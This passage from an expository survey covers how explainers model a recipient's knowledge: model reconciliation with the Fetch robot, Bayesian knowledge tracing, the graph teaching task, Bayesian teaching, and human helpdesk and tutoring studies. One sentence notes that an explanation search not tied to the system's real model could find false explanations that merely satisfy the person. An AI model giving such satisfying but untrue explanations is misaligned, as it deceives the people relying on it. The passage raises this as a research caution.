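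Mary can also explain before anyone asks. She compares her own beliefs with those she attributes to Bob and looks for a *discrepancy*, a statement that she believes is true and thinks he believes is false. She then looks for something that she believes would stop him from ruling that statement out, which is a weaker goal than making him believe it. Explaining unprompted suits a patient who thinks that medicines from the supermarket are harmless and so never asks. But the definition covers only false beliefs. If a doctor has no opinion about a patient's kidneys, she does not disagree with the system, so there is no discrepancy to find, although Shvo and colleagues say that one could extend the notion.

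All of this runs on Mary's beliefs about Bob, and these may be wrong. Shvo and colleagues work through three mistakes:

- Mary forgets that Bob was there when they found the hole. She tells him about the rain and the hole, which is more than he needs.
- She mixes him up with Tom and tells him only about the hole. Bob knew that already and still does not know about the rain, so the explanation fails.
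- She thinks that he already knows the floor is wet, and says nothing.

Overestimating what Bob knows is the worse mistake, because it leaves him without an explanation, while underestimating it only makes him listen to an extra sentence. Shvo and colleagues note elsewhere that Mary could explain the floor to Bob and Tom together by mentioning both the rain and the hole. She would not have to know which of them lacks which fact. In this example, modelling each recipient saves words but is not necessary for a successful explanation. The saving matters more when there are many facts that a recipient might lack.

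### Correcting a person's model of the system

Planning is the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal. Earlier planning programs justified a plan using their own model of the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called this a soliloquy, because the person watching may have a different model. Their alternative, *model reconciliation*, is still in use. For instance, *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* applies it to cases where a user and a robot disagree about the state of the world.

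The system has a planning model, M^R, which lists the available actions, what each one requires, changes and costs, the starting situation and the goal. The person has their own version of that model, M^H. The system chooses a plan π* that is the cheapest in M^R. If π* is not the cheapest in M^H, or would not work there at all, the person has a reason to ask about it. An explanation is a set of corrections to M^H, each of which brings it into line with M^R in one place. Write M̂ for the corrected model, C(π*, M̂) for what the plan costs in it, and C*(M̂) for the cost of the cheapest plan in it. The explanation is *complete* if

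C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂).

The person can then no longer think of anything better.

Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its task is to carry a block to another place. Let every action cost 1. The robot picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down, at a cost of 4. The person expected it to pick up the block, move and put it down, at a cost of 3. Three things are missing from the person's model:

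- *The arm rule:* the robot can move only with its arm tucked.
- *The torso rule:* the robot can move only with its torso lowered.
- *The tucking effect:* tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot does not need a separate crouching action.

With three possible corrections there are only eight cases, and one can check them all by hand.

| Corrections the person accepts | Cheapest plan in the person's model | Its cost | Cost of the robot's plan |
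|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | 4 |
| Arm rule | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 |
| Torso rule | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | 4 | Does not work |
| Tucking effect | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | 4 |
| Arm rule and torso rule | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 | Does not work |
| Arm rule and tucking effect | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 |
| Torso rule and tucking effect | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | 4 | 4 |
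| All three | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 |

Telling the person the arm rule, "I can only move with my arm tucked," is enough. The person would then find no better plan than the robot's, even though they would still be wrong about two things. Chakraborti and colleagues call the smallest set of corrections that achieves this a *minimally complete explanation*. Neither of the other two rules would be enough alone. With only the torso rule, for example, the person would expect the robot to crouch and would think its actual plan could not work.

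But if the person later learns the torso rule as well, the short explanation no longer makes sense of the plan, because they do not know that tucking lowers the torso. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set of corrections after which the plan stays optimal whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. Here it takes two corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues give the torso rule and the tucking effect, and the table shows that the arm rule and the tucking effect would also work. The two pairs are formally equivalent, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, reports that users value theoretically equivalent corrections differently.

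The torso rule and the tucking effect would also no longer be enough if tucking cost 2 and both sides knew it. The person would see that crouching lowers the torso at a lower cost, and would want to know why the robot tucked its arm instead.

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the person's model and tries corrections one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. After each attempt, it solves the planning problem again to check whether the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. The first set of corrections that makes the plan optimal is the explanation. To shorten the search, the program can start with corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects.

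The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts instead from the robot's own model and puts the person's mistakes back in, looking for the largest set of mistakes that can stay without ever making the plan look wrong. The explanation must correct every mistake outside that set. With Fetch, the person can remain ignorant of the arm rule or the torso rule, but not both. When a set of mistakes makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. In four test problems with ten differences between the models, this cut the number of models searched from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

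How much an explanation can leave out depends on the task. In four problems about stacking blocks, the two models differed in ten places and a minimally complete explanation needed two or three corrections. In four delivery problems with five differences, it needed four or five, so it could leave out at most one. Search time also rises steeply with the number of differences. On the block problems, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten. These figures are from 2017, but the number of possible sets of corrections still doubles with every added difference.

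### Beliefs about the explainer

M^H is the person's model of the robot, not of the world. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish two things a system may need to estimate. One is the person's goals and abilities, which the system needs to know to help or stay out of the way. The other is what the person thinks the system's goals and abilities are, which it needs to know to behave as expected or explain why it did not. The second estimate is a second-order model.

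Whether an explainer needs a second-order model therefore depends on the subject of the explanation. If the subject is the medicine, the gap in the patient's understanding concerns her kidneys, and a model of what she believes about them may be enough. If the subject is the system's behaviour, the gap is a missing or false belief about the system, and any representation of that gap, however crude, is a second-order model.

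Even explaining the medicine can require a model of what the doctor thinks the system knows. Shvo and colleagues distinguish disagreements that the explainer notices from those that the recipient notices. Suppose the doctor remembers a normal kidney test and assumes that the system is working from somebody else's record. She believes that she and the system disagree, and she believes she knows why. The system can respond to her assumption only if it represents what she thinks it knows; otherwise it may just repeat the number.

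Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues go further in *Bridging the Gap*, arguing that people and AI systems need second-order models in both directions to get the full benefit of working together. They want each side's model to be explicit and visible to the other side, which could then correct it. This would let the doctor see that the system assumes she has not read the blood test, and tell it that she has. But this is a position paper, and they acknowledge that little research has examined how to show users the system's model of them or what effect that would have.

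In model reconciliation, corrections also move the second-order model towards M^R, the model that produced the plan, so every correction is true of the system. For systems without such a readable model, Sreedharan and colleagues propose learning an approximate one in terms of concepts the user specifies, and calculating how confident one can be in the explanation. This also addresses missing concepts, but the explanation's fidelity then depends on how accurate the approximation is. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that if corrections need not agree with M^R, the same search will find false explanations that satisfy the person.

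### What the models take for granted about the recipient

If M^H is accurate, and the person changes exactly the beliefs that the explanation corrects, then a complete explanation will always make the plan optimal in their eyes. No experiment with people could prove this, but the proof is only about M^H. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to learn this model and that they assume it is available, in the same format as the robot's. In their tests, they produced the "human" models by randomly deleting requirements and effects from the robot's model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) summarizes later user studies as favourable to the approach.

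Other systems start from the same assumption. In *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Theory of Mind for Transparency in HRI*, Jakubczak, Sridharan and Mansouri describe a simulated robot that goes to fetch a cookbook for a woman. The book is not in its usual box in the kitchen, and the robot finds it in the living room. She asks why the robot went there. The robot compares its beliefs with its model of hers, finds that she still thinks the book is in the kitchen, and tells her that somebody may have moved it. The robot can select the right explanation from everything it has observed only because its designers supplied the model of her beliefs.

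Sreedharan and colleagues also discuss systems with less information, which may have an incomplete model of the person, learn a simple substitute from data about people, or assume a typical user. Inferring somebody's knowledge from their behaviour requires probabilities, which these logical models mostly leave out. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), users instead add constraints to the planning problem by asking contrastive questions. Somebody who asks "Why didn't you just crouch?" has told the robot which alternative they have in mind, so it does not need to guess. Like the menu in the clinic, this works for people who have a question.

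Model reconciliation also assumes that the person can plan as well as the machine. On this account, someone who knows all three facts about Fetch but has not worked out that tucking takes care of both the arm and the torso would need no explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that people are not perfectly rational planners, and suggest that a more realistic assumption could be used without changing the basic algorithms much.

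The remaining assumption is that people change only what they have to. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments. Participants read a general rule, such as that worried people find it hard to concentrate, and a fact about a particular case, then learned something that contradicted the conclusion that followed from them. They could restore consistency by giving up the fact or by changing the rule. In the first experiment, 62 participants explained the contradiction in their own words, and 83% of the explanations that could be classified implied a change to the rule. In the second, 60 participants received an explanation from a source described as trustworthy, for instance that people with good coping strategies can concentrate despite their worries, and 86% of the revisions changed the rule.

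Vasileiou and colleagues call these revisions non-minimal because a rule carries more information than a single fact. But they acknowledge that standard theories of belief revision allow either change, so these two results are only weak evidence against those theories. The third experiment provides stronger evidence because it replaced each rule with several specific instances, so changes could be counted. The 60 participants made an average of 2.14 or 2.87 changes, depending on the type of problem, where one would have been enough, and 3.81 where two would have been enough. Some of the extra changes may be sensible inferences, though, because the explanations described circumstances in which the rule fails, which is a good reason to doubt several of its instances at once.

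An explanation that makes only one correction can fail when the recipient draws a sensible inference from it. Suppose the recipient hears that Fetch can move only with its arm tucked, and guesses that it must also crouch to avoid falling over. The guess is correct, but the recipient does not know about the tucking effect, so the robot's plan no longer works in their model, and they want to know why the robot never crouched. A monotonic explanation would have prevented this because it stays valid whatever true beliefs the recipient adds, though it would not protect against a wrong guess.

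## Probabilistic models of finding a gap and choosing what to say

The robot Fetch can pick the right correction because its designers supplied the person's model. The clinic's system has no such model, so it must infer what the doctor does not know from the pages she opens, what she asks and what she prescribes. Designers have worked on this problem since around 1980, and their first approach used lists.

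BLAH, a program that Weiner described in 1980, kept two views of its knowledge, its own and the user's. According to Gilbert's *Explanation and dialogue* (1989), the user's view held the facts and deductions that the program assumed the user already had. To explain its advice, BLAH took a record of the steps behind it, deleted those in the user's view, split the rest into smaller explanations and turned them into English.

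Cawsey's EDGE, which explained electronic circuits, revised its list of what the user knew during the conversation. Carberry, in a review of *Explanation and Interaction*, Cawsey's book about the program, calls the list an *overlay model*, which marks each of the system's own concepts according to whether the user knows it or might know it. EDGE set the first marks from a stereotype of people with the user's stated level of expertise. A user's answer could change the mark on one concept, and it could also change the presumed level of expertise, which altered many marks at once. If an explanation failed, EDGE could withdraw an assumption about the user and plan again. Cawsey had people use EDGE to learn about four circuits, but mainly to find ways to improve the program, so the trial does not show that the user model made the explanations better.

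Tracking only what somebody knows, and not the rest of their beliefs, may be a sensible way to save computing effort. Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026) modelled agents that have limited computing effort for predicting what others will do. They found that such agents often do best by tracking which facts another agent also knows, instead of representing the content of its beliefs. The simulated agents tended to make mistakes in the same cases as young children and non-human primates.

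### Estimating knowledge from right and wrong answers

Lists have trouble with luck. A student who answers correctly may have guessed, and one who answers wrongly may have slipped. *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, a method from 1994 that tutoring programs still use, therefore keeps a probability for each skill. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, set out the standard version. L is the current probability that the student has mastered the skill, S is the chance of a wrong answer despite mastery (the slip rate), and G is the chance of a right answer without it (the guess rate). Bayes' rule then gives a new estimate L′:

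- After a right answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
- After a wrong answer: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

Suppose an online course asks new doctors whether a patient with an eGFR of 28 may take naproxen, a drug similar to ibuprofen. Let the probability that a doctor knows the rule (L) be 0.4, the probability that a doctor who knows it answers wrongly (S) be 0.1, and the probability that a doctor who doesn't know it guesses correctly (G) be 0.2. Out of 100 such doctors, 40 know the rule, and 36 of them answer correctly. Another 12 guess correctly. A right answer therefore raises the estimated probability that a doctor knows the rule from 0.4 to 36/48, or 0.75. Only 4 of the 52 wrong answers come from doctors who know the rule, so a wrong answer lowers the estimate to about 0.08.

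The method then adjusts the estimate for learning and forgetting between questions. If T is the chance of learning the skill before the next question and F is the chance of forgetting it, the next estimate is L′(1 − F) + (1 − L′)T. With T at 0.1 and no forgetting, an estimate of 0.75 rises to 0.775, and one of 0.08 rises to 0.17.

These estimates depend on the slip and guess rates, which nobody observes. Pradhan and colleagues note that several sets of values can fit the same data equally well. Suppose that only 30% of the doctors know the rule at the start, and that the others guess correctly 30% of the time. If they learn at the same rate as before and never forget, the predicted share of right answers is the same as under the first set of values at every question, starting at 48%. But a right answer to the first question now raises the estimated probability that a doctor knows the rule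 to only 0.56. A course that moves on when this estimate reaches 0.7 would do so under the first set but keep explaining under the second. With enough doctors' individual sequences of answers, it can be easier to tell the two sets apart.

Some parameter values make no sense. For example, if they imply that doctors who don't know the rule answer correctly more often than those who do, a right answer lowers the estimated probability that a doctor knows it. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* finds that requiring the model to behave reasonably narrows the possible values considerably. Pradhan and colleagues recommend starting from plausible parameter ranges and reporting how uncertain the results are, whereas most software gives only a single best value.

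Knowledge tracing finds gaps but does not determine what to say about them. An estimate of 0.08 means that the doctor probably does not know the rule, but the course still needs a way to choose whether to state the rule, explain the blood vessels or set another question.

### Inferring which link a learner lacks

The *graph teaching task* combines inference with a choice of what to say. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* used the task with people. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) later used it to study language models.

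A learner moves down through a network of circles and collects the points in each one they reach. The learner knows what every circle is worth but only some of the links between circles, and takes the best path they know. A teacher sees all the links, all the points and the path the learner took, and may then reveal one link. The learner then plans again.

In an example from the task instructions, the learner starts at circle 0, which links to circles 1, 2 and 3. Circle 1 leads to 4 and 5; circle 2 leads to 4, 5 and 6; and circle 3 leads to 5 and 6. In the last step, circle 4 leads to 7 and 8; circle 5 leads to 7, 8 and 9; and circle 6 leads to 8 and 9. Circle 7 is worth three points, circle 1 is worth two, and circles 2, 5 and 8 are worth one each. The others are worth nothing.

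The learner goes 0–1–5–8 and scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If the teacher reveals the link from 5 to 7, written (5,7), the learner will go 0–1–5–7 and score 6. Revealing (5,9) would not change the learner's path, because 0–1–5–9 scores only 3.

The *Bayes-optimal teacher* is a mathematical model of how to make this choice. There are 17 links, so the learner might know any of 2¹⁷ = 131,072 sets of links. For each set T_L, the model computes whether a learner who knew exactly those links would have taken the observed path ζ, a method called *inverse planning*. The learner must know (0,1), (1,5) and (5,8), because they just used them. They must be missing (5,7), or they would have scored 6. They must also be missing at least one of (1,4) and (4,7), because 0–1–4–7 scores 5.

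The model then calculates the expected gain from revealing a link x:

U(x; ζ) = Σ P(T_L | ζ) × [V(T_L with x added) − V(T_L)]

Here V is the best score a learner can get with a given set of links, and the sum runs over all possible sets, weighted by their probability given the path. Revealing (5,7) adds two points in every remaining case, so its expected gain is two points. Revealing (4,7) adds one point only if the learner doesn't know that link but knows (1,4). If all sets were equally likely at the start, this is true in about a third of the remaining cases, so the expected gain is about a third of a point.

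Much of this certainty comes from assuming that the learner chose well. Harootonian and colleagues also define a weaker model that keeps every set in which the path was possible, even if a better path was available. Under that model, it is uncertain whether the learner knows (5,7), and the expected gain from revealing it falls from 2 points to just under 1.

A much simpler rule also gets this example right. It adds up the points at the two ends of each link and reveals the link with the highest total, ignoring the learner's path. The total for (5,7) is 1 + 3 = 4, and no other link has more. A teacher who reveals (5,7) here may have worked out what the learner lacks, or may just have picked the link with the most points.

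To separate the two, we can use a different learner on the same graph with the same points. This learner goes 0–2–5–7 and scores 5. The simple rule still picks (5,7), which the learner has just used. The only better path is 0–1–5–7, which scores 6, so the learner must not know (0,1), (1,5) or both. If we treat these three cases as equally likely, the gains are as follows, though ties between paths change the numbers slightly.

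| Link revealed | Points at its two ends | Expected gain, learner who went 0–1–5–8 | Expected gain, learner who went 0–2–5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,7) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| (1,5) | 3 | 0 | About 1/3 |
| (4,7) | 3 | About 1/3 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 2 | 0 | About 1/3 |
| (1,4) | 2 | About 1/3 | 0 |
| (5,9) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One could patch the rule so that it never reveals a link the learner has just used. For the second learner, it would then have to choose between (1,5), which may help, and (4,7), which cannot. The patch is also a small recipient model, because the teacher's choice now depends on what the learner evidently knows. A recipient model matters for the second learner but adds nothing for the first, since the simple rule already finds the best link. A test with only learners like the first therefore could not show whether a teacher had a recipient model.

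### Choosing examples by what the learner will conclude

Revealing a link states a fact outright, but teachers often give examples from which the learner has to generalize. *Bayesian teaching* is a theory of which examples to choose. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) argues that a teacher should choose the examples that most increase the learner's belief in the correct idea, rather than pick true ones at random. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with even numbers. The examples 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally likely as random draws, but a learner who sees three 2s will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

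Let h be the idea to teach and d the example. Two equations describe the teacher and the learner:

- P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α
- P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(h) is the learner's prior belief in h. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples, and when it is 0 the teacher chooses at random. Each equation contains the other because the teacher anticipates what the learner will conclude, while the learner takes into account that the teacher is trying to help. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) solve the two equations by starting with a learner who expects random examples, then recalculating the teacher and learner in turn until the numbers stop changing.

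The patient in the clinic should avoid every drug in ibuprofen's family. Suppose for simplicity that the family has four members: ibuprofen, naproxen, diclofenac and celecoxib. Before the conversation, she thinks she is equally likely to have to avoid all four or only ibuprofen. The doctor then tells her not to take ibuprofen. How strongly she should now believe that she must avoid all four depends on how she thinks the doctor came to mention that drug.

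- *It came up by chance.* She had asked about ibuprofen, so the doctor would have said the same thing in either case. Her belief stays at 0.5.
- *The doctor picked at random from the drugs she must avoid.* With four drugs to avoid, the doctor would have named ibuprofen one time in four; with one, always. Her belief falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2.
- *The doctor picked the most helpful example.* Naproxen would have told her at once that the problem goes beyond ibuprofen. With α at 1, a helpful doctor who wanted to convey the whole family would name ibuprofen only one time in 16. Her belief falls to about 0.06, and further rounds of the calculation lower it more.

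The clinic's system mentions ibuprofen because the patient asked for it. If she assumes that it chose the example to help her, she may go home and buy naproxen. Although the explanation is about medicine, the system needs either a second-order model, which represents what she believes about how it chooses its words, or an explicit sentence, such as "avoid ibuprofen and all similar painkillers".

Bayesian teaching also covers demonstrations. In Ho and colleagues' version, a teacher may take a roundabout path because it makes the goal or the rules clearer to someone watching. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) applies the theory to explanations of image classifiers.

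### When the assumed learner is wrong

Both the Bayes-optimal teacher and Bayesian teaching are optimal only for the learner they assume. Ham and colleagues tested such an assumption with necklaces of ten orange or green beads. A teacher had to convey three short patterns by making one necklace that contained them all. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the colours. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three patterns, but 13 wrong sets of patterns would also fit the first necklace and 46 would fit the second, so the Bayesian model prefers the first.

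In an experiment with 295 participants, learners identified the patterns better from the model's necklaces than from randomly chosen necklaces that contained the right patterns, and best from necklaces that human teachers had made. Ham and colleagues suggest that human teachers assume things about learners that the model leaves out, such as a habit of reading from left to right. The model fit the teachers' choices best when it included this habit.

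The riskiest assumption in the graph task is that learners always find the best path they know. A learner might know the link (5,7) and overlook it. Suppose that half of all learners know this link, that one in five of those overlook it, and that learners who don't know it or overlook it take the path 0–1–5–8. One in six learners on that path then knows the link. The Bayes-optimal teacher would put the probability that a learner on that path knows the link at zero, because it has no equivalent of the slip rate in knowledge tracing. This hardly matters for the graph, since reminding a learner of the link might help as much as telling them something new, but it matters more in the clinic. When a doctor prescribes ibuprofen to a patient on ramipril, she may not know a fact about ramipril or may only have failed to make an inference, and the prescription is the same in both cases.

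Gilbert thought that typical exchanges with a computer provide too little data to choose among more than a few broad stereotypes of users, and that these are too coarse to fit an explanation closely to anyone. He was writing about the programs of the 1980s, when users typed much less to a computer than they do now, but his point still applies to a clinic system that receives only a prescription and a click.

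### Gaps for which the model has no variable

A probabilistic model can only detect gaps that its designer has given it variables for. Knowledge tracing, for example, needs a list of skills. If the course has a variable for "knows that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys" but none for "knows what a filtration rate is", a patient who doesn't know what a filtration rate is will look like someone who hasn't learned that ibuprofen can be harmful. The course will keep repeating that ibuprofen can harm her kidneys, and the estimated probability that she knows this will stay low.

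The graph teacher cannot represent false beliefs either, because it assumes that the learner's links are a subset of the real ones. A learner who believes in a link from 3 to 7 that does not exist fits none of the 131,072 sets. If this learner tried to use the link, every set would have probability zero and the calculation would fail. EDGE's overlay had a similar limit, since it could mark only concepts that the system had.

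Bayesian teaching handles false beliefs better, because the learner can start out favouring a wrong idea. But Ham and colleagues' version assumes that both sides know every idea under consideration. If the patient has never thought of painkillers as coming in families, her starting probability for "avoid the whole family" is effectively zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no example can raise it from zero. Somebody has to introduce the idea to her before any example can support it.

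Designers can add variables for common misconceptions. Gilbert reports that the best tutoring systems of his time represented the "bugs" in a student's knowledge and how the student acquired that knowledge. But each two-valued variable doubles the number of possible states. Seventeen links give 131,072 sets, and 40 facts would give about a trillion. *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching* (2016) describes earlier general methods as too computationally demanding for real applications and proposes estimating the sums from samples. Sampling makes larger models practical, but it cannot find a concept that was left out of the model.

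Neural versions of knowledge tracing can learn their own internal variables from students' answers. Pradhan and colleagues report that they often predict answers more accurately than the classical method, though the advantage shrinks on several datasets once the classical method allows for forgetting. Pradhan and colleagues also say that the networks are uninterpretable and offer little insight into learning. This is a serious drawback for an explainer, because a network may predict that a doctor will get the next question wrong without identifying what she needs to hear.

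### Asking instead of inferring

A teacher can also find a gap by asking a question. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) presents artificial teachers that weigh the benefit to the learner against the cost of teaching, and the same comparison can show whether a question is worth asking. The learner who went 0–2–5–7 lacks (0,1), (1,5) or both, and revealing either link gains about a third of a point on average. Suppose the teacher first asks, "Do you know the link from 0 to 1?" A third of the time the answer is yes, and revealing (1,5) then gains a full point. Otherwise the teacher reveals (0,1), which gains a point half the time. The average gain rises to two thirds of a point, so the question is worth asking if it costs less than a third of a point.

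A question would not help the explainer choose a link for the learner who went 0–1–5–8, because the best link is already certain. So a recipient model can help an explainer decide when to ask and what to ask about.

Gilbert's "maximum presumption" strategy needs almost no model of the recipient. The explainer assumes that the recipient already knows everything necessary and lets them ask for whatever is missing. Gilbert thinks people usually talk this way, except in special contexts such as teaching. Like the menu of questions, the strategy fails for a patient whose false belief gives her no reason to ask.

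*Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models* (Moore and Paris, 1992) combined a user model with follow-up questions. Moore and Paris argued that nobody can guarantee a complete and accurate model of a user, and that human experts don't have one either. In a conversation they recorded, a teacher suggested using numbers as codes for arithmetic operations. The student confused these codes with the numbers that set the order of operations, and the teacher learned of this only from the student's next question. Their program recorded the assumptions it made about the user while planning each explanation. If the user typed "Huh?", it could look for the assumption that was probably wrong and try a different explanation.

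The program still needed the user to signal trouble, and polite replies reveal little about whether the user understands. Suppose that 95% of patients who understand a warning say "I see, thank you", and that 80% of those who don't understand it say the same. If the system's initial estimate that a patient understands is 0.4, the knowledge-tracing formula raises it only to 0.44 when she thanks the doctor. Asking her which painkiller she will buy instead would be much more informative. If her answer had the slip and guess rates from the doctors' course, a correct answer would raise the estimate to 0.75 and a wrong one would lower it to 0.08.

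## Experiments with human explainers

The teachers in these models benefit from representing the learner because the models' designers set up the problem that way. People explain things to one another without computing expected gains, and some explain well. It takes experiments to find out whether they do so by representing what the other person doesn't know.

Some psychologists build theory of mind into the definition of teaching. *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes the view of Strauss and colleagues that a teacher must be able to represent the learner's mind, and so see that the learner knows less or has something wrong. By that definition, someone who informs a learner by following a rule of thumb has not taught. *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (2026), a review, objects that such accounts confuse the purpose of teaching, which is to promote learning in others, with how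 the teacher achieves it. They also overlook simple rules like those behind teaching in some non-human animals. An experiment can only test whether explainers must model the recipient if it measures what the recipient learns separately from what the explainer thinks. Ideally, the experimenter also changes what the explainer thinks and measures the effect on learning.

### Telling experts what a layperson knows

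An experiment with a computer helpdesk came close to this ideal. Wittwer (2005) describes it in *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons*, as part of a project with Matthias Nückles and Alexander Renkl. Sixty advanced computer science students each advised one psychology or humanities student by typed messages from a separate room. Each layperson sent six questions, such as what an FTP server is or why the printer prints only one frame of a web page and how to fix it. The experimenters had written the questions, so the wording was the same whoever sent them. The laypersons could then write back as often as they liked.

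One group of experts saw a short form at the top of the screen. It showed ratings of their layperson, on five-point scales, for general computer knowledge, internet knowledge, and understanding of two technical terms relevant to the question. The ratings came from tests the layperson had taken beforehand. A second group of experts saw no form. A third saw the same kind of form, but with ratings drawn at random from those of earlier participants.

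The laypersons wrote answers to the six questions before and after the exchange. Two raters, who did not know which group anyone was in, scored each answer from 0 to 3.

| What the expert saw | Average score before | Average score after | Average gain | Questions the layperson sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings | 0.46 | 1.97 | 1.52 | 2.15 |
| No ratings | 0.68 | 1.66 | 0.99 | 4.35 |
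| Random ratings | 0.58 | 1.37 | 0.80 | 4.70 |

The laypersons learned most when the form accurately described them individually. Random ratings did not help, which suggests that the form does more than remind the expert that a layperson will read the answer.

The advantage over having no form is less certain than the table suggests. The laypersons in the first group happened to start with slightly lower scores, and the advantage shrinks from 0.53 points to 0.31 if only final scores are compared. Wittwer's main statistical test compared correct ratings with random ones and gave no weight to the group without a form. Going by the reported averages and spreads, the gain with correct ratings was about 2.3 standard errors above the gain without any, so that difference is probably not due to chance. The difference between random ratings and none could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore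 does not establish that distorted information was worse than no information, although Wittwer concludes that it impaired learning.

The experiment also doesn't quite rule out the possibility that the form helped by reminding the experts that their reader was not an expert. Random ratings may have misled the experts about as much as the reminder helped them. A fourth group, given a form with only the words "Your reader is not an expert", could have separated the two effects.

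Laypersons whose experts had no ratings asked twice as many questions as those whose experts had correct ratings, and still ended up knowing less. In every group, more than four in five of the questions were about something the layperson had not understood. These results cast some doubt on the idea that a loop of follow-up questions can replace a recipient model.

It is harder to tell how the experts used the ratings. They wrote somewhat longer explanations for people who knew less (a correlation of −0.32), but Wittwer found no substantial relation between the ratings and the number of examples or technical terms. Wittwer suggests that the experts may have checked the form whenever they were about to use a term, to decide whether it needed an introduction. A count of terms would show little sign of this.

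The experts got this benefit without having to infer anything about the layperson's mind, because a test had already measured the layperson's knowledge. In an earlier version of the experiment, by Nückles and Stürz, the laypersons rated their own computer knowledge instead, and the results were similar. So the helpdesk studies support the value of an accurate recipient model, but they provide little evidence about the ability to build one from a conversation, which is usually called theory of mind.

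Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2008) followed this up by comparing the two directions of error, and found that underestimating a learner's knowledge harmed learning as much as overestimating it. This fits poorly with the logical account of Mary and the wet floor, where underestimating what Bob knew only gave him an extra sentence to read. Real explanations have limited space, so an expert who uses a message to explain what a browser is has probably left out something the layperson needed to know about proxy servers. In the clinic, then, writing every warning for the least informed reader is not a safe default either.

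### What explainers notice without help

Experts do not usually get a form, and they are prone to the *curse of knowledge*, the tendency to assume that other people know what one knows oneself. Wittwer describes two 1999 experiments by Hinds in which experts systematically underestimated how difficult laypersons would find a complex task. In 1981, Alty and Coombs analysed face-to-face sessions between computer advisers and their clients. The advisers rarely tried to find out what a client already knew or checked whether the client was following, and clients often did not understand the advice.

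The psychologist Raymond Nickerson proposes that this happens because people take their own knowledge as a first guess at what a random person knows, then adjust the guess as they learn about the individual. The curse of knowledge occurs when they adjust too little. On this theory, the form on the helpdesk screen worked by giving experts a better starting point than their own knowledge.

Explainers can also do well by using their own reactions to predict the learner's. This may be why people taught better than the Bayesian model in the necklace experiment by Ham and colleagues, since a teacher can look at a necklace and guess how a learner will read it without representing that particular learner. The method works less well when the two people are less alike. For example, a nephrologist's own reaction to the word "filtration" is a poor guide to her patient's.

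Tutoring fits least well with the claim that an explainer must model what the recipient does not know. Students learn a good deal from individual tutors, yet tutors seem to be poor at diagnosing students' misunderstandings. In 1987, Ralph Putnam studied experienced teachers who tutored children in addition. They mostly followed a planned sequence of topics and exercises, which he called a curriculum script, and seldom tried to find out why a child made mistakes. In 2004, Michelene Chi, Stephanie Siler and Heisawn Jeong found that tutors could judge how much of the correct account a student had grasped, but were poor at recognizing the student's own, mistaken account.

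*Diagnosis and repair?*, a study of online medical counselling by Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues, cites research showing that tutors and expert advisers generally do not notice how a layperson's understanding differs from the correct one. When they do notice, they often just present the correct information without explaining what is wrong with the layperson's view. An explainer who does this has a model of the recipient but doesn't use it, as when a patient says, "But I buy it at the supermarket," and the doctor repeats that her kidneys are weak.

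The tutors' success does not show that recipient models are unnecessary, because a tutor who can judge how much of the correct account a student has grasped already has one. It is roughly the kind of model that EDGE kept in its list of concepts. The tutors lacked a model of false beliefs, but a good script covers the gaps that most students have, in a sensible order, and the student's wrong answers show the tutor where to slow down. Observing that tutors teach well with a coarse model does not show how much better they would teach with a finer one. The helpdesk experiment did make a comparison of that sort, and the better-informed experts did better.

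### Reasoning about the learner or following a rule

The studies of experts and tutors measure what explainers achieve or notice, but not how they choose what to say. The graph teaching task is better suited to studying that choice, because the link a teacher reveals can show whether the teacher reasoned about the learner or just went for the highest points.

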